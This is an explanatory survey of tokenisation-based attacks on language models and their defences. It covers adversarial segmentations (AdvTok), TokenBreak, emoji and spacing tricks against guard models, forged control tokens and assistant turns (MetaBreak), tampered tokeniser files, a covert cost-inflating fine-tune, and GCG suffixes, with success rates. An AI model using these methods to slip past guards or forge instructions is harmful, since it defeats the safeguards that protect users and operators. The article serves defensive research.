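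The substitutes also need separate testing. If Geh and colleagues are right that safety training carries over poorly to unusual segmentations, replacing a glitch token with a non-canonical sequence could in principle weaken refusals. Unsafe replies became rarer in Tang and colleagues' experiment, but the program changed the tokenisation of only one string in each request and left the harmful wording in its canonical tokens.

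## Alternative segmentations of the same text

The repairs for glitch tokens change how a model receives one odd string and leave the rest of the request in its usual tokens. Geh and colleagues instead moved the token boundaries in a harmful request without changing any of its characters. Models that refused the request in its usual tokens sometimes complied when it was split differently.

*Adversarial Tokenization* uses the word "penguin" as an example. Llama 3's tokeniser splits it into "p" and "enguin", but the vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". Both pairs decode to the same seven letters, so a reader can't see the difference. Every experiment in the paper assumes that the attacker can send token IDs, because the tokeniser would split the text into "p" and "enguin" again.

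### Distance from the canonical segmentation

Geh and colleagues measure how far a segmentation strays by counting its new tokens, meaning those that the canonical segmentation doesn't have in the same place. "Peng, uin" has two new tokens, so its distance is 2. Spelling the word letter by letter gives a distance of 6, since the "p" was already there. (Formally this is an edit distance in which inserting a token costs 1 and deleting one costs nothing.)

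The left-to-right count that gave seven segmentations for "lower" can be extended to distances. Let N(i, k) be the number of ways to split the first i letters using exactly k new tokens, with N(0, 0) = 1. Then

N(i, k) = Σ N(i − |t|, k − c(t))

where the sum runs over every vocabulary entry t that ends at letter i, |t| is its length, and c(t) is 0 if the canonical segmentation has t in that place and 1 if it doesn't. For "lower" in the toy vocabulary, this gives one segmentation at distance 0, one at 2, two at 3, two at 4 and one at 5. Geh and colleagues do equivalent bookkeeping with a graph, which lets them draw random segmentations at any distance they choose.

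They first checked whether models still understand such input. They asked three small models, Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), fifteen multiple-choice questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They tested 128 random segmentations at each distance, and accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew but didn't collapse.

A similar experiment used a single request for malware, with 32 replies generated for each of 16 random segmentations at every distance. Replies to the canonical segmentation tended to get the lowest StrongREJECT scores, meaning they gave the least useful help. Llama 3's scores rose with distance and then fell, perhaps because the model was losing the meaning of the request, while OLMo 2's trended upward. One request is weak evidence, but the results suggest that an attacker can make some progress with random segmentations alone.

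### Searching for a compliant opening

Their search method, AdvTok, improves on random sampling. The attacker picks an opening for the reply that agrees to the request, such as "Sure, here is how to", and looks for the segmentation that makes this opening most probable. The assumption is that a segmentation that favours one compliant opening will also favour others with different wording. If v is the segmentation of the request, q is any text before it, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the opening, the search tries to maximise

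p(r | q, v) = p(r₁ | q, v) × p(r₂ | q, v, r₁) × …

Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best segmentation, so AdvTok searches in small steps. It defines the neighbours of a segmentation as those at distance 2 from it, meaning that exactly two of their tokens are new. The number of neighbours grows at most with the square of the number of tokens. In the poster *Adversarial [Token,iza,tion]*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck list several segmentations of "sloth", which Llama 3 normally splits into "s" and "loth". Three of them, "sl, oth", "slot, h" and "s, l, oth", are neighbours of this canonical segmentation, but "sl, ot, h" is not because it has three new tokens.

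At each step the program computes the probability of the opening for every neighbour and moves to the neighbour that gives the highest. Suppose the opening has probability 0.002 after "sl, oth", 0.005 after "slot, h" and 0.001 after "s, l, oth". The program moves to "slot, h" and repeats the process from there for a fixed number of steps. A real search does this for the whole request at once.

Geh and colleagues argue that such steps can lead from any segmentation to any other, by splitting tokens into characters and merging them again. Strictly, this also requires neighbours at distance 1, because a merge adds only one new token. Without them, the search in the toy vocabulary could go from "h, er" to "h, e, r" but not back.

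To save computing time, the search in these experiments tried only 128 random neighbours at each step. It started from a random segmentation because searches from the canonical one got stuck at lower probabilities. A more thorough search might therefore improve on these results.

### Results on three models

Geh and colleagues used 665 harmful requests from three public sets: AdvBench (520), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). For each attack, they generated 32 replies per request and averaged the StrongREJECT scores. They compared AdvTok with GCG, which adds an adversarial suffix; AutoDAN, which evolves text to put before and after the request; and FFA, which wraps the request in a fixed cover story. Because AdvTok adds no text, they could also combine it with each of these attacks by changing how the request was segmented inside the longer prompt. The table gives the average scores on AdvBench.

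| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical request) | .023 | .020 | .015 |
| AdvTok | .275 | .150 | .214 |
| GCG | .073 | .170 | .044 |
| AutoDAN | .060 | .429 | .239 |
| FFA | .022 | .109 | .447 |
| GCG + AdvTok | .113 | .167 | .236 |
| AutoDAN + AdvTok | .099 | .390 | .670 |
| FFA + AdvTok | .041 | .250 | .458 |

AdvTok was the best single attack on Llama 3 by a wide margin. On Gemma 2, AutoDAN scored almost three times as high as AdvTok, and GCG scored slightly higher than AdvTok. On OLMo 2, FFA scored about twice as high as AdvTok, and AutoDAN scored slightly higher. On the two smaller sets, AdvTok again raised the score of every model, with the largest increase on Llama 3 (from .176 to .517 on Malicious) and the smallest on Gemma 2 (from .042 to .104).

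Combining attacks produced the highest score in the table, .670 on OLMo 2, but it didn't always help. Adding AdvTok to AutoDAN lowered the score on Gemma 2, and on Llama 3 every combination scored lower than AdvTok alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training may have included known jailbreaks, in which case adding jailbreak text to a prompt would make a refusal more likely.

Llama 3's average of .275 appears to reflect some fully harmful replies rather than many vague ones. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the top harmfulness rating to 23.65% of its replies under AdvTok, compared with 1.06% for the plain requests. The figures are 6.14% and 0.55% for Gemma 2, and 10.79% and 0.29% for OLMo 2. These rates are for single replies, not for the best of several tries.

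The comparison doesn't include random segmentations of the same requests, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the search. The models are also small, so the results may not carry over to the much larger ones that companies now offer.

### Guard models and injected text

Geh and colleagues tested the segmentations they had found for Llama 3 on LlamaGuard, and those for Gemma 2 on ShieldGemma, without optimising them against either guard. LlamaGuard classed 3.27% of the plain AdvBench requests as safe, and 16.15% when AdvTok had segmented them. The rate rose from 9% to 16% on Malicious and from 33.33% to 55.56% on Masterkey. ShieldGemma already classed 53.27% of the plain AdvBench requests as safe, so its rise to 63.27% matters less.

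When Geh and colleagues applied jailbreaks to harmless questions, the average probability that LlamaGuard assigned to "unsafe" rose from 0.02 to 0.57 with GCG and 0.95 with FFA, but only to 0.03 with AdvTok. LlamaGuard seems to react to the typical wording of known attacks, and AdvTok adds no wording.

This test assumes that the service passes the attacker's token IDs straight to the guard, which is possible because each guard shares its model's tokeniser. A guard with a different tokeniser would have to receive text and encode it again. A service could also re-encode the text for LlamaGuard, which would bring its miss rate on AdvBench back to 3.27% even if the main model still received the altered tokens.

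Geh and colleagues' last experiment tested prompt injection. An honest user sends a harmless request in canonical tokens, and an attacker appends an instruction to print an offensive sentence. The researchers combined 11 requests, 8 wordings of the instruction and 5 sentences, and generated 64 replies to each of the 440 combinations. They counted a reply as a success if it contained the sentence and no refusal phrase. Changing the segmentation of the attacker's part raised the average success rate in all three models, from 5.8% to 77.0%, from 36.6% to 74.6% and from 24.0% to 47.8%. The count misses some successes because the models often misspelled the sentence, such as by writing "Kyll" for "Kill".

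The increases are large, but the test assumes an unusual attacker. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page controls only its text, which the tokeniser will encode canonically. The attacker could choose the segmentation only by altering the tokens between the tokeniser and the model.

### Why understanding might survive when refusal doesn't

These results fit Geh and colleagues' conjecture that a model's understanding of text carries over to unseen segmentations more than its refusal behaviour does. They add in their poster that pre-training text includes typing errors, odd spacing and many languages, whereas the data for later training is heavily curated. In their conference talk, they say they don't yet know why understanding carries over, but suspect that misspellings in the training text play a part.

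Zheng and colleagues provide much better evidence for the first half of the conjecture. They tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks written in non-canonical tokens. One version split the canonical tokens further at random, and another used single characters. (The random version would never produce "peng, uin", which crosses a canonical boundary.) The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept.

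| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored higher with normal tokenisation also kept more of their performance, and finer splits generally did more damage. All three models coped better when they could write out an answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the models write in canonical tokens even after an unusually tokenised prompt, so they soon have some canonical text to work from. A model writing a long reply to a harmful request would have the same advantage.

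On some tasks, an unusual segmentation even helped. Llama 3.1's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100, 000, 0". Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, which nearly doubled accuracy on ten-digit sums. For the other tasks in this table, they split the prompt into single characters.

| Task (Llama 3.1 8B) | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
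| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing a description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The second half of the conjecture, that later training is too small to generalise to other segmentations, fits Zheng and colleagues' results less well. Models with only pre-training responded to character-level prompts with near gibberish. They began to answer such prompts fluently during instruction tuning, even though the training text was in canonical tokens. Zheng and colleagues reproduced the effect by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on a single instruction dataset for one pass. A modest amount of later training can therefore affect how a model responds to segmentations it was never trained on.

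Further tests may help reconcile this with AdvTok. When asked to repeat a word split into single characters, the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%, so both recognised the words. But neither could reliably tell a correctly spelled word in single characters from a real misspelling. The pre-trained version chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the tuned version 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pre-trained model tries to continue the apparent misspellings, while the tuned model has learned to write fluently whatever the prompt looks like.

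A model needs to write fluently whatever the prompt, but whether it refuses has to depend on what the prompt asks for. Refusal may therefore rely more than fluency does on the particular tokens that appeared in safety training. If so, how well a behaviour holds up under alternative segmentations would depend on the kind of behaviour as well as the amount of training data. Typed misspellings, which attackers can use on text-only services, could also weaken refusals in a similar way.

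Safety training evidently carries over to some extent, since Llama 3 still did not give a maximally harmful reply about three-quarters of the time under AdvTok. The attack also does not require near-perfect understanding. OLMo 2 7B retained the smallest share of its performance in Zheng and colleagues' tests, yet AdvTok raised its AdvBench score about fourteenfold.

Knowledge editing and unlearning alter or remove what a trained model knows. Like refusal, these changes are made late in a model's development and may not apply to every segmentation of a prompt. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes Toketive, an attack that gets around them by varying the segmentation of an unchanged prompt, as AdvTok does with refusal. If this incomplete coverage of segmentations is the underlying problem, training on varied segmentations should help. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026)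 tests such training against the same greedy search.

### When the opening closes

The attack fails completely against a service that accepts only text, because the service's own tokeniser produces the canonical segmentation. A service that accepts token IDs can get the same protection by decoding them to text and encoding that text again before the model receives it. The model is then as likely to refuse the request as if the attacker had typed it.

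Researchers can use the same round trip to test whether an attack would work on a text-only service. They decode the prompt, encode it again and check whether the IDs match. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness research, checks the whole conversation this way, because earlier tools checked only the attacker's part and missed merges at its edges. In the toy vocabulary, "low" and "er" are each unchanged by the round trip on their own, but when adjacent they merge into "lower". AdvTok's non-canonical segmentations always fail this check.

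Geh and colleagues write that re-encoding solves the problem completely only if tokens and strings correspond one to one, but in most deployed models several token IDs can decode to the same string. In Gemma 2, for example, IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". They count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

The defence still works if an attacker sends the less usual ID for "q", because the service decodes the input to the letter "q" and the encoder always turns a given text into the same IDs. Re-encoding discards the sender's choice of tokens, which is the information the defence needs to remove.

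The pair counts also probably overstate how common duplicates are. If just 787 of Llama 3's 128,256 entries decoded to the same symbol, they would form 787 × 786 / 2 = 309,291 pairs, almost all the pairs counted. Tokens that hold only part of a multi-byte character are likely candidates, because software often decodes each to the same placeholder symbol. Gemma 2's second "q" is probably a byte-fallback token.

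Re-encoding prevents customers from choosing a segmentation that suits their task, such as grouping digits from the right, though the provider can still do this for them after re-encoding. A provider that repairs glitch tokens by replacing their IDs must re-encode first, because re-encoding afterwards would undo the repair. Control tokens need separate handling, since the service must preserve the markers it added without letting users create new ones by typing them.

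Re-encoding doesn't protect downloaded models, because an attacker who runs the model can skip that step. The attacker also has other options, such as fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing, so AdvTok probably adds little to what they can already do.

Organisations that host open models for other people have more to gain from re-encoding. Software for running models can accept token IDs directly, and *Nameless Tokenization* (2026), which tests defences against forged control tokens, sends its prompts in that form. If an organisation lets outsiders submit token IDs without re-encoding the input, they can use AdvTok against its model. AdvTok's search needs the model's probabilities, but outsiders could run the search on their own copy of the same model.

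### Longer token sequences as a way to raise costs

Models can also write in non-canonical tokens, and an attacker could exploit this to make a model more expensive to run. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a company that hires a contractor to fine-tune its model. The contractor secretly trains the model to write ordinary replies in smaller tokens, so each reply takes longer because the model needs one step per token. Training on replies split as finely as possible cut one model's accuracy by more than nine percentage points, so Wang and colleagues partly rejoin the pieces using the tokeniser's merges. Across four models, replies then averaged 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens as their canonical encoding. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy fell by at most 1.53 points on three models and rose on the fourth. In a test with 50 prompts, generation took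 2.44 times as long, although the visible text was about 10% shorter. Five checks for suspicious prompts and repetitive replies flagged 18% of cases, compared with 22% for the original model. None of the five re-encodes the reply, which would expose the attack because the altered models' replies had around twice as many tokens as their canonical encoding, whereas a normal model's reply has about the same number.

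## Filters and models that read the same text as different tokens

AdvTok needs an attacker who can send token IDs. An attacker who can send only text can instead exploit a service that runs two programs on the same message, because the two may split it into different tokens. A guard model may classify its tokens as harmless while the main model's tokens still convey the harmful request. A log of the conversation doesn't reveal this difference because it shows only one message.

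BPE produced the token "er" at the end of "tower", but longest match did not. A filter trained to react to that token would therefore catch the word with BPE and miss it with longest match.

### One extra letter

*TokenBreak* (2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, uses such differences in tokenisation against text classifiers, small models that sort text into categories such as spam, toxic language or prompt injection. The attacker adds a letter to the front of the words the classifier relies on. Yeung (2026), in *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, gives the example of "instructions" becoming "finstructions". A person reads this as a typing error, and most large language models in effect treat it as one. But the tokeniser of DistilBERT, a small model that can serve as a classifier, splits the word into "fins", "truct" and "ions", so the classifier no longer receives the token it learned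 to associate with attacks.

DistilBERT uses WordPiece, whose longest-match rule picks "fins" over "f" at the start of "finstructions". That token takes the first three letters of "instructions", and WordPiece splits the rest of the word into fragments. BPE can also break up the word if the added letter merges with its neighbours before the word's own merges are complete.

An added letter is less likely to break up a word under Unigram, which compares the probabilities of whole segmentations. If "f" had probability 0.001 and "instructions" 0.0001, splitting "finstructions" into those two tokens would have probability 10⁻⁷. Splitting it into three fragments with probability 0.0001 each would have probability 10⁻¹², so Unigram would keep "instructions" whole.

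*TokenBreak*'s results match this reasoning. Its attack worked on classifiers with BPE and WordPiece tokenisers but not on those with Unigram tokenisers. However, each kind of tokeniser came with its own family of models, so the Unigram classifiers may have resisted the attack for some other reason.

The proposed defence provides better evidence because it changes the tokens without changing the classifier. A Unigram tokeniser splits the text, and a program then translates its tokens into the classifier's own. This reduced the attack's average success rate from 33.09% to 12.63%. *TokenBreak* doesn't report how the translation affects accuracy on ordinary text. The translated tokens may be non-canonical for the classifier, which lowered accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' tests of larger models. Anyone who adopts the defence should therefore measure its false alarms first.

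Giving the guard the main model's tokeniser might not stop the attack. If that tokeniser also broke up "finstructions", the large model could probably still recognise the word, but the small classifier might not. LlamaGuard shares Llama 3's tokeniser but still missed more harmful requests under AdvTok. Yeung recommends inspecting prompts both as raw text and as tokens.

### A fix that removed the spaces

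Meta's Prompt Guard models, which are built to detect jailbreaks and prompt injection, show how a repair can move a weakness elsewhere. Cisco describes how an attacker could get past the first version by deleting a prompt's punctuation and putting spaces between its letters. The documentation for *Prompt Guard 2* mentions a tokenisation fix meant to counter adversarial tokenisation.

In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) found from the new tokeniser's settings that its normaliser deletes every space before a Unigram tokeniser splits the text. This is presumably the fix for spaced-out letters, since it joins them back into words. But it also removes the boundaries between words, so the end of one word can combine with the start of the next in a single token. In one of Chester's prompts, "put instructions" became "putin", "struction" and "s". The guard was supposed to protect Qwen 2.5,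 whose BPE tokeniser kept the two words separate because its merges can't cross a space.

The guard gave that prompt an 82% chance of being safe, while Qwen treated it as an instruction to obey. Chester later got the guard's score up to 99% with a different prompt, using a program that lists the vocabulary entries that would break up a chosen word. These are a few handmade examples with no success rate, and Chester has no formula for prompts that a target model will always accept. But they show that a Unigram tokeniser isn't enough protection on its own.

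Giving the guard Qwen's tokeniser would defeat this trick, because the guard would also keep the words apart, but spaced-out letters might then get through again. A service could run the guard on the text both with and without spaces and block the message if either version looked harmful, but this would take more computing and probably cause more false alarms.

### Replies broken up by emojis

Some guards check the model's replies, which the attacker doesn't write. *Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2024) gets around this by giving the model an example that leads it to put emojis inside the words of its reply.

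TokenBreak's extra letter works only if the guard's tokeniser attaches it to the wrong piece, but an emoji in the middle of a word splits the word in practically any tokeniser. The fragments have different embeddings from the whole word, and the guard may fail to connect them. Giving the guard the main model's tokeniser wouldn't help, since both would get the same fragments. The attacker can ignore the emojis when reading the reply.

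To measure the effect of splitting alone, Wei and colleagues inserted spaces or emojis into the words of 1,432 harmful replies. The table shows the share of replies that each model still classed as unsafe. For the last column, a small separate model chose the insertion point that changed each word's embedding most.

| Model used as guard | Unchanged | Space | Emoji, random position | Emoji, chosen position |
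|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldLM | 78.4% | 40.0% | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama Guard | 81.3% | 64.6% | 39.0% | 35.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 51.3% |
| WildGuard | 93.2% | 61.2% | 60.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Gemini | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.6% | 97.7% |

All four specialised guards got worse, while the general-purpose commercial models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may have been trained on similar text.

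In the full attack, GPT-3.5 wrote the emojis itself in response to 552 jailbreak prompts. The share of replies that ten models classed as unsafe fell on average from 62.4% to 50.4%. ShieldLM's share again fell the most, from 58.3% to 25.0%, and this time GPT-4's also fell, from 84.1% to 77.5%.

This is weaker evidence about tokenisation, because asking for emojis made GPT-3.5 write new replies. Some may have been less harmful than the originals, in which case the guards were right to pass them. Wei and colleagues also counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, a method that Souly and colleagues found unreliable. The emoji's meaning also affected the commercial models' detection rate, which usually fell with an innocent face and often rose with a rude gesture or a devil.

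*SelfGrader* (2026) repeated the emoji test and found Llama Guard unstable. Its own detector, which uses a model's next-token scores instead of a written verdict, detected unsafe replies slightly better with emojis than without them.

### When typed text becomes a control token

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. A chat template arranges the conversation, using control tokens to mark where each turn starts and ends and whether it belongs to the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool the model has called. In training, these tokens appear only at real turn boundaries, and the model learns to treat the text after them according to whose turn it is.

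Each control token also has a written form, which the developers of open models publish. Tokeniser software normally looks for these written forms before it applies any merges. If a user types one, the software produces the real control token, and the model cannot distinguish it from one added by the service. An attacker could therefore include these written forms partway through a web page so that the model treats the page as finished and the text that follows as a new system instruction.

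In this case the problem arises because the same tokeniser encodes both the service's template, which has to produce control tokens, and the user's text, which must not produce them.

*Nameless Tokenization* audited the tokenisers of 256 popular chat models and found that all of them turned typed markers into control tokens. Hugging Face's software has an option that encodes the markers as ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenisers still converted some typed markers with it switched on. The option covers only tokens the model's publisher has labelled as special, and publishers often omit the markers for tool calls and tool results. These markers matter most for agents, models that act through tools and often read text from strangers.

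Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much more effective a forged turn is when its markers become control tokens than when the same characters become ordinary tokens. They placed forged turns in simulated tool results and counted how often the model called a tool the attacker had named. For example, one of Qwen3's markers has twelve characters and can reach the model as one control token or six ordinary ones. The table gives the attack success rates for 400 cases in which the attacker's tool does direct harm.

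| Model | Control tokens | Same characters as ordinary tokens | Turns labelled in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Ordinary tokens make the sequence longer, which might have disrupted the models' responses. Zhan and colleagues checked this by keeping the control tokens and splitting other words until the lengths matched. The success rate changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

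Qwen3 8B is the exception in the table. It writes out its reasoning before it acts, and when Zhan and colleagues suppressed that reasoning, the attack's success with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. Qwen seems to need the reasoning to infer from the wording that a new turn is supposed to have begun.

### What sanitising achieves and costs

A service can sanitise text by deleting any control markers typed in it, replacing them with a placeholder or swapping their characters for look-alikes. *Nameless Tokenization* instead encodes untrusted text with a second encoder that has the same ordinary vocabulary but cannot produce control tokens. The template program inserts the control tokens directly as IDs.

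The second encoder preserves the user's text, which matters to someone debugging a chat template, for example. In a test that asked models to copy, count or blank out markers, accuracy was 59.9% with the second encoder, 23.0% with placeholders, 8.5% with standard tokenisation and 2.2% with deletion. On ordinary tasks, the second encoder averaged 88.9% and standard tokenisation averaged 89.1%.

Sanitising helps most when something else already makes the model more likely to resist injected text. When the system message only described the task, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with real control tokens, 92.8% without them, and 93.0% with misspelled markers. When the system message also told Llama 3.1 8B to treat the user's text as data, a forged turn succeeded 98.3% of the time with control tokens and 50.0% without them, while an injected instruction in plain text succeeded only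 4.1% of the time.

The second encoder can also make an attack more successful. Without real control tokens, a forged system turn stays inside the user's turn as ordinary text, and the average success rate of that attack rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. Where developers had trained a model to separate instructions from data, the training worked better than the second encoder, which added no further protection. However, the training lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 11.4 points.

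### Jailbreaks with control tokens

*MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses control tokens for jailbreaks and combines four techniques. The basic technique, response injection, forges an assistant turn that has already begun to agree to the request, so that the model continues it. The service adds its own assistant marker after the user's text, which would normally interrupt the forged turn. Turn masking avoids this by forging several short assistant turns in a row, so that one more fits the pattern. Input segmentation puts markers inside sensitive words to get them past a guard, and semantic mimicry replaces the control tokens if the service removes them.

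On 440 potentially unsafe requests, the first two techniques raised the average success rate across four open models from 28.0% to 62.0%. The rate was 28.6% when randomly chosen ordinary tokens replaced the control tokens, so the control tokens account for nearly all of the gain. A language model judged the replies, and a manual check of 50 MetaBreak cases found that it made errors in both directions that would roughly cancel out.

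Input segmentation cut the share of prompts that LlamaGuard flagged from 80.2% to 19.4%. When LlamaGuard protected Llama 3.3, a model with the same tokeniser, 54.5% of the requests still succeeded. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in ability, since the 70-billion-parameter main model can put a broken word back together and the 8-billion-parameter guard often can't.

They also tested seven online services in 2025. Five were chatbots on the platforms Poe and HuggingChat, and two were programming interfaces.

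| Service | Plain request | MetaBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Poe) | 13.6% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (HuggingChat) | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (Poe) | 21.4% | 50.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B (Poe) | 14.3% | 47.5% |
| Phi-4 (Poe) | 21.4% | 39.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic's interface) | 23.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's interface) | 23.4% | 55.5% |
| Average | 22.3% | 59.8% |

The templates for Claude and GPT-4.1 aren't public, so Zhu and colleagues attacked these models without typing control tokens. They used an ordinary interface feature that lets developers label each message with a role. They labelled their own text as the assistant's, and the service added the real markers. Sanitising the text wouldn't prevent this. The provider would have to restrict or verify the assistant messages that customers send, but many applications need such messages to pass on the earlier part of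 a conversation. The average for the five chatbots alone is about 61%.

### Ordinary tokens that stand in for control tokens

In laboratory tests, removing all control tokens from the prompts reduced MetaBreak's average success rate to 26.4%, slightly below that of a plain request. Replacing the control tokens with ordinary tokens that have similar embeddings, a technique called semantic mimicry, restored the rate to roughly its original level.

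Cosine distance, the measure that Land and Bartolo used on some embedding tables, is a poor way to find these substitutes because it ignores length. In three of the four models, the rows of control tokens are far shorter than those of ordinary tokens. The average lengths in Llama 3.3 are 0.006 and 0.816. Zhu and colleagues therefore minimise the straight-line distance between the two rows,

d(v₁, v₂) = |v₁ − v₂|

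Suppose a control token had the row (0.03, 0.04). The row (3, 4) points in the same direction, so its cosine distance is 0, but its straight-line distance is 4.95. The row (0.04, 0.03) is a better substitute because it is only 0.014 away, although it points in a slightly different direction. On Phi-4, using slightly less similar substitutes lowered the success rate by 33.9 percentage points.

Zhan and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they tested an adaptive attacker. Their defence encoded all the markers as ordinary tokens. The attacker tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings per model and chose the best one on separate cases.

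| Model | No defence | Defence, best of six fixed spellings | Defence, best spelling found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

On every model except Qwen, the best spelling used ordinary tokens with embeddings close to those of the control tokens. In another test, on Llama 3.1, Zhan and colleagues left the forged markers in place but replaced their embeddings with those of the nearest ordinary tokens. The attack succeeded 98.4% of the time, as often as with the real embeddings. The second encoder in *Nameless Tokenization* guarantees that text can't produce a control token's ID, but it doesn't block ordinary tokens that work almost as well.

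An attacker needs the model's weights to find these substitutes, but can then type them into any text-only service that runs the same model. Several of Zhu and colleagues' substitutes are odd fragments of programming identifiers. They resemble the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found, many of which also have short rows. Replacing such entries, as *GlitchPatch* does, might therefore remove some of the substitutes, though neither Zhu and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues tested this.

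### Altered tokeniser files

An attacker who can change the tokeniser's files doesn't need to send the model anything. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, changed single vocabulary entries in Phi-4's tokeniser file. After an edit to the entry for "://", every web address the model wrote led through a server the attacker chose. After another, a request to list the files in a folder produced a command that deleted one. The model's weights and the IDs it predicted stayed the same, but the tokeniser decoded those IDs into different text. Sharing the altered file with a guard wouldn't help, and a guard that checked the IDs would miss the change, so the final check should use the decoded text that a tool or user will receive. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so models derived from an altered copy inherit the fault. Divyanshu recommends checking the integrity of all the files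 before deployment and having publishers sign the whole package, because security scans tend to concentrate on the weights and on malicious code. A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the publisher signed them, but it doesn't protect against a publisher who altered them before signing.

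## Adversarial suffixes and the vocabulary they are built from

Zhu and colleagues compared embeddings to find ordinary tokens that could stand in for control tokens. An attacker with a copy of the model can also use a program to try tokens from the whole vocabulary until some combination makes the model comply. The attacker adds the resulting string, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a request. It usually looks like gibberish.

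*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). Like AdvTok, GCG tries to maximise the probability that the model's reply starts with an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is". But GCG adds new characters after the request. Re-encoding the input, which defeats AdvTok, therefore doesn't stop GCG if the typed suffix still produces the intended tokens.

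### How the search works

If r is the opening and x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, GCG tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −log p(r | x)

Raising the probability of the opening from 0.1% to 10% lowers the loss from 6.9 to 2.3.

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. Llama 2 has 32,000 vocabulary entries, which allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of that length. Even changing one token at a time gives 640,000 options at each step, far too many to run through the model. GCG narrows them down with the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each number of an embedding. If e is the current token's row in the embedding table, e′ is the row of a possible replacement and g is the gradient at that position, the estimated change in the loss is

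(e′ − e) · g

A single calculation gives g for every position, so the program can estimate the effect of every swap with little compute. It shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, picks 512 of the resulting 5,120 swaps at random, and runs the model on each. It then makes the swap with the lowest measured loss and repeats the process. In 500 steps it tests 256,000 suffixes.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and token swaps are rarely small. Suppose the current row is (1, 1) and g is (−2, 0), so the loss falls as the first number grows. A token at (2, 1) has an estimated effect of −2. A token at (3, 6) has an estimated effect of −4 and ranks higher, although most of the move is in a direction where the gradient is zero. *TAO-Attack* (2026) criticises this preference for large steps and proposes prioritising direction. GCG relies on its 512 trial runs to filter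 out bad estimates.

GCG found a working suffix for 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna 7B, an older open chat model, and for 56 of 100 to Llama 2 7B. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84 of 100 new requests to Llama 2. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) later found that GCG succeeded less often on larger models, and that judging replies by how they began greatly overstated its success.

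The search also works without the gradient. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) tried replacement tokens at random but chose more carefully which position to change. This outperformed the original GCG by about 30% for the same number of trial runs. An attacker can therefore run such a search without the model's weights, provided the model reveals enough about its output probabilities.

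### Suffixes that fail when typed

GCG works with token IDs, so it can return a sequence that the tokeniser would never produce from text. In an example from Hayase and colleagues, the search selects the tokens "abc" and "def", but the tokeniser always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". When the suffix is entered as text, the model therefore looks up different embeddings, and the loss measured for the original pair no longer applies.

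GCG programs usually decode each candidate, encode it again and discard it if the token IDs have changed. But *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that if every candidate fails, the program keeps them all. The search can then continue with a suffix that wouldn't work as text, so researchers need to repeat the check on the final result.

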